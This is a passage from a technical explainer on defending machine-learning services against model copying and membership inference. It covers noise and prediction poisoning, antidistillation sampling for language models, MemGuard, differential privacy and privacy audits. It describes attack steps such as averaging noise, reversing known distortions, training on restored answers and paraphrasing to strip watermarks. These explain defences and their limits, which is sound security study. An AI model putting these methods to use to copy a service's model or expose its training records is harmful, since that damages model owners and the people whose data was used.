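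Attackers can also average out random noise. If a service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each forecast, the average of 100 answers to the same query has an error of about 0.05. The service can prevent this by always returning the same answer to the same query, but an attacker can then average the answers to slightly different queries. Prediction poisoning resists averaging better because its distortion isn't random. Orekondy and colleagues tried repeating each query, with and without cropping and flipping the images, and the defence remained effective.

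An attacker who knows how a systematic distortion works may be able to reverse it. In the example above, the defence turned (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into (0.56, 0.16, 0.28) with a budget of 0.36. The defence always adds half of the budget, 0.18, to the class it boosts. If the attacker guesses that this is the third class, they can subtract 0.18 to get its original probability of 0.10. They can then scale up the other two probabilities until all three sum to 1, which gives back 0.7 and 0.2. With three classes, there are only three guesses to try.

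*D-DAE* (2023) automates this kind of recovery. The attacker trains their own models and applies known defences to them to get pairs of original and distorted answers. One network learns to identify which defence a service is using, and another learns to approximately restore the original answers from the distorted ones. The attacker then trains the copy on the restored answers.

*ModelGuard* (2024) aims to withstand attackers who try to recover the original probabilities from the released ones. It limits how much information the released probabilities contain about the originals, while keeping the distortion within a set limit. If many different originals lead to the same released answer, an attacker can't tell which one produced it. But as long as the released answer has the right label, the attacker can still train on labels, so this kind of defence can't make the copy worse than a label-only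 copy.

### Defending the text of a language model

A language model that returns only text has no scores to distort, so the owner has to change the words. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this as the model chooses each token, by raising the probability of tokens that would harm a copy trained on them.

To estimate the harm, the owner uses a stand-in for the copy with parameters θ, and computes g, the direction in which changing θ would most quickly increase its errors on some chosen task. The harm score of a possible next token v is

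Δ(v) = [ln p(v; θ + hg) − ln p(v; θ)] / h,

where p(v; θ) is the stand-in's probability for v and h is a small number. A positive score means that moving the stand-in towards more errors also makes v more likely. Training a copy to predict v should therefore tend to move it in the same harmful direction. The model samples each token with probability proportional to

exp(ln q(v)/T + λΔ(v)),

where q(v) is its ordinary probability, T controls how random the text is, and λ sets the strength of the defence. A large λ would damage the answers as well as the copy.

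Liu and colleagues tested this method and two others in their 2026 benchmark. The other two are DOGe, which retrains the layer that chooses the words, and Trace Rewriting, which has a model rewrite each answer before the customer sees it. Each attack used 1,000 queries to train a copy of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, starting from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the accuracy of the copies.

| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
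|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |

Only one of the nine combinations lowered accuracy by more than about a point, and two raised it. In that one case, antidistillation sampling also reduced the similarity between the copy's responses and the target's from 0.142 to −0.074, which is no better than unrelated text. The benchmark gives no error margins, so the small differences may be due to chance. It is also a limited test of prevention, because the undefended SeqKD copy's responses already hardly resembled the target's, with a similarity of −0.019, so a defence had little resemblance to remove.

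The benchmark also covers defences that try to identify a copy afterwards. Three of them put a hidden statistical signal in the target's responses and test whether the copy has inherited it. Their results varied by attack. The test used by one of them, Radioactivity, gave a p-value of about 0.000000025 on the QEDKS copy, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of the signal. But a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked responses gave almost the same p-value, so the test must have been reacting to something else.

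A fourth method, DuFFin, compares a suspect's answers with the target's on 508 questions. It tended to rate unrelated models as more likely to be copies than the real copies were, with an AUC of 16.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The benchmark's query detectors were also inconsistent. Two flagged all of the QEDKS traffic but almost none of the SeqKD traffic.

Attackers can also paraphrase the responses before training on them, or translate them into another language and back. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this weakened the Radioactivity signal but also made the copied models worse. Translating into French and back lowered one copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

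### Distorting scores to hide membership

Rounding can hide some evidence of membership. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, an email had an average logit of 4 in filters trained with it and 2 in the others. If the service rounds confidences to two decimals, an attacker who labels the email a member only when the answer is 1.00 would identify about 10% of members, with a false-positive rate of 0.05%. With one decimal, an answer of 1.0 covers everything above 0.95. About 85% of filters trained with the email would return it, but so would 17% of the others. A single answer could then never identify a member with confidence, though the attacker could still query altered versions of the email.

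*MemGuard* (2019) adds noise designed to confuse the attacker. The owner trains an attack model like Shokri and colleagues', then searches for noise that brings its estimate as close as possible to 50%, meaning that it can't tell whether the record is a member. If s is the original set of scores, n is the noise and A is the owner's attack model, the defence minimises

|E[A(s + n)] − 0.5|,

where E is the average over the random choice of noise. The noise must leave the predicted label unchanged, and its average size must stay within a budget. The defence controls the average by adding the noise only some of the time.

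MemGuard never changes the labels, so it has no effect on an attacker who uses only labels. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this type of defence confidence masking, and their label-only attacks got past it. MemGuard can still make membership inference harder, since label-only tests usually need many more queries. But the model still responds differently to its training examples, and MemGuard hides only one sign of that.

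### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one record in the first place. Let M be a training method that makes some random choices, and let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that D contains one extra record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ,

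and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the chance of any result. The δ allows for a small failure of that promise and should be close to zero.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Choose any attack, and let S be the set of all models for which it would call the extra record a member. If the owner trained on D, the record is a member, so the chance that the model is in S is the attack's true-positive rate. If the owner trained on D′, the record isn't a member, and the chance is the false-positive rate. The definition therefore gives

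true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

This argument holds however the attack works, whether the attacker uses labels or scores, sends unlimited queries, or has stolen the model's parameters. The table shows what the limit means when δ is practically zero.

| ε | Most members an attack can identify at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest chance that an accusation is correct, if one candidate in 1,000 is a member |
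|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 40% | 29% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 75% |

At ε = 8, the formula allows a true-positive rate of almost 300%, so the guarantee doesn't limit how well an attack can do, though an attack may still fail.

The standard way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, the training program computes the gradient for each record separately and shrinks any that exceed a fixed length. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the model. The length limit restricts how far one record can move the parameters, and the noise hides a movement of that size. This all happens during training, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as customers send queries. If the owner instead added noise to each answer, every answer could reveal a little more.

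The guarantee covers one record at a time. If someone contributed 100 emails, the factor for all of them together can be as large as e^(100ε), even before counting δ. To protect people, and not only single emails, the owner must limit the effect of everything one person contributed.

Limiting the effect of each record also limits what the model can learn from rare ones. A spam filter can still learn to catch lottery scams, because its training data contains thousands of them. But a private price model may learn little from a market crash that appears on only one day in its training data, although that day may matter a great deal to a trader.

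### Using an attack to check a privacy claim

The same inequality can test whether a training method is as private as its owner says. Rearranged, it becomes

ε ≥ ln[(true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate].

An auditor trains models with and without certain records, attacks them, and puts the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates into the formula. The likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of the members of one image data set at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If δ is practically zero, ε for that training method must be at least ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4, so a claim that it was 1 would be wrong.

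An audit can disprove a privacy claim but not prove one, because an attack may fail only because it is weak. The loss threshold identified no members at the same false-positive rate, so an audit using it at that rate would have found no evidence against even a claim of perfect privacy.

The auditor must also allow for chance. Suppose an attack identifies all 20 members in a test and wrongly flags none of 20 non-members. Using 95% confidence limits, these results are consistent with a true-positive rate as low as 86% and a false-positive rate as high as 14%. The audit therefore shows only that ε is at least about 1.8, although the observed rates alone would seem to imply an infinite ε. Stronger claims require many more records or many more trained models.

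### How tests can flatter a privacy defence

Only tests can show whether a defence without a mathematical guarantee works. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr argue that these tests have often made defences look better than they are.

Researchers report an attack's average success, which can hide the complete exposure of a few people. A defence may lower the average without protecting those people at all, so Aerni and colleagues recommend measuring how well it protects the most vulnerable records.

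Weak attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Testing MemGuard only with attacks that rely on its altered scores shows how well it fools those attacks. A fair test would also include an attacker who knows about the defence and ignores the scores. Likewise, when a defence changes how the model is trained, researchers should test it with shadow models trained the same way.

Aerni and colleagues also compared DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy, with defences that have no formal guarantee. None of those defences balanced privacy and accuracy better, even though the DP-SGD models had an ε too large for the formal limit to mean much. An ε of 8 can therefore be worth having in practice, but the evidence for its value comes from attacks, so the owner needs to test the model with strong ones.

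### Why private training doesn't prevent copying

Differential privacy protects the training records but not the finished model. Tramèr and colleagues show this with a training method that ignores the data and sets every weight and the intercept of a logistic regression to zero. The method is perfectly private (ε = 0) because adding or removing a record never changes the resulting model. But the model returns 0.5 for every input, a logit of zero, so an attacker can recover it exactly by solving the usual d + 1 equations.

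The same is true of a useful private model. The noise in DP-SGD changes the weights that training produces, but those weights are then fixed, and the attacker can solve for them as before. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, private training could lower a copy's accuracy, but mostly by making the target less accurate. For a similar effect on the copy, it reduced the target's accuracy far more than prediction poisoning did.

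Tramèr and colleagues suggest applying differential privacy to the model's parameters instead, so that an answer would barely help an attacker tell similar sets of weights apart. They leave open how this would work and how strong the protection would have to be. The protection can't be very strict over many queries, because customers need answers that depend on the weights.

### What the defences cost honest users

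A spam filter can hide its score without affecting most users, who see only whether a message is in their inbox or their junk folder. But a company needs the score if it sets its own threshold or sends borderline messages to a person for review. Changing verdicts is worse than hiding scores because it puts mail in the wrong folder.

A trader who uses the size of a forecast to decide how much to buy can lose money when the forecast is distorted. Kariyappa and Qureshi acknowledge that defences like theirs are unsuitable for customers who use a model's confidence in later decisions. Zhao and colleagues say that protecting a model without making it much less useful is particularly difficult in high-stakes applications.

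A simple model shows how large the loss can be. Suppose buying an amount q of a share brings an expected gain of fq − cq²/2, where f is the true forecast and the second term covers risk and trading costs. The best amount to buy is f/c, for a gain of f²/2c. If the service adds an error e to the forecast, the trader buys (f + e)/c and gains (f² − e²)/2c. Over many trades, the trader loses a share of the gain equal to the average of e² divided by the average of f².

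Suppose the forecasts are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

| What the service returns | Share of the gain lost |
|---|---|
| Forecast rounded to 0.01 | 0.02% |
| Forecast rounded to 0.1 | 2% |
| Forecast plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 25% |
| Only "buy" or "sell" | 36% |
| Forecast plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 | 100% |

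The random noise would do little to stop someone from copying a linear model. Suppose an attacker knows the 50 features a forecaster uses and records 10,000 answers, each with noise of 0.1. Fitting the weights to all the answers averages out most of the noise, so the copy's forecasts differ from the model's noise-free forecasts by only about 0.007. The attacker would lose about 0.1% of the gain by trading on the copy, while customers trading on the service's noisy answers would lose 25%.
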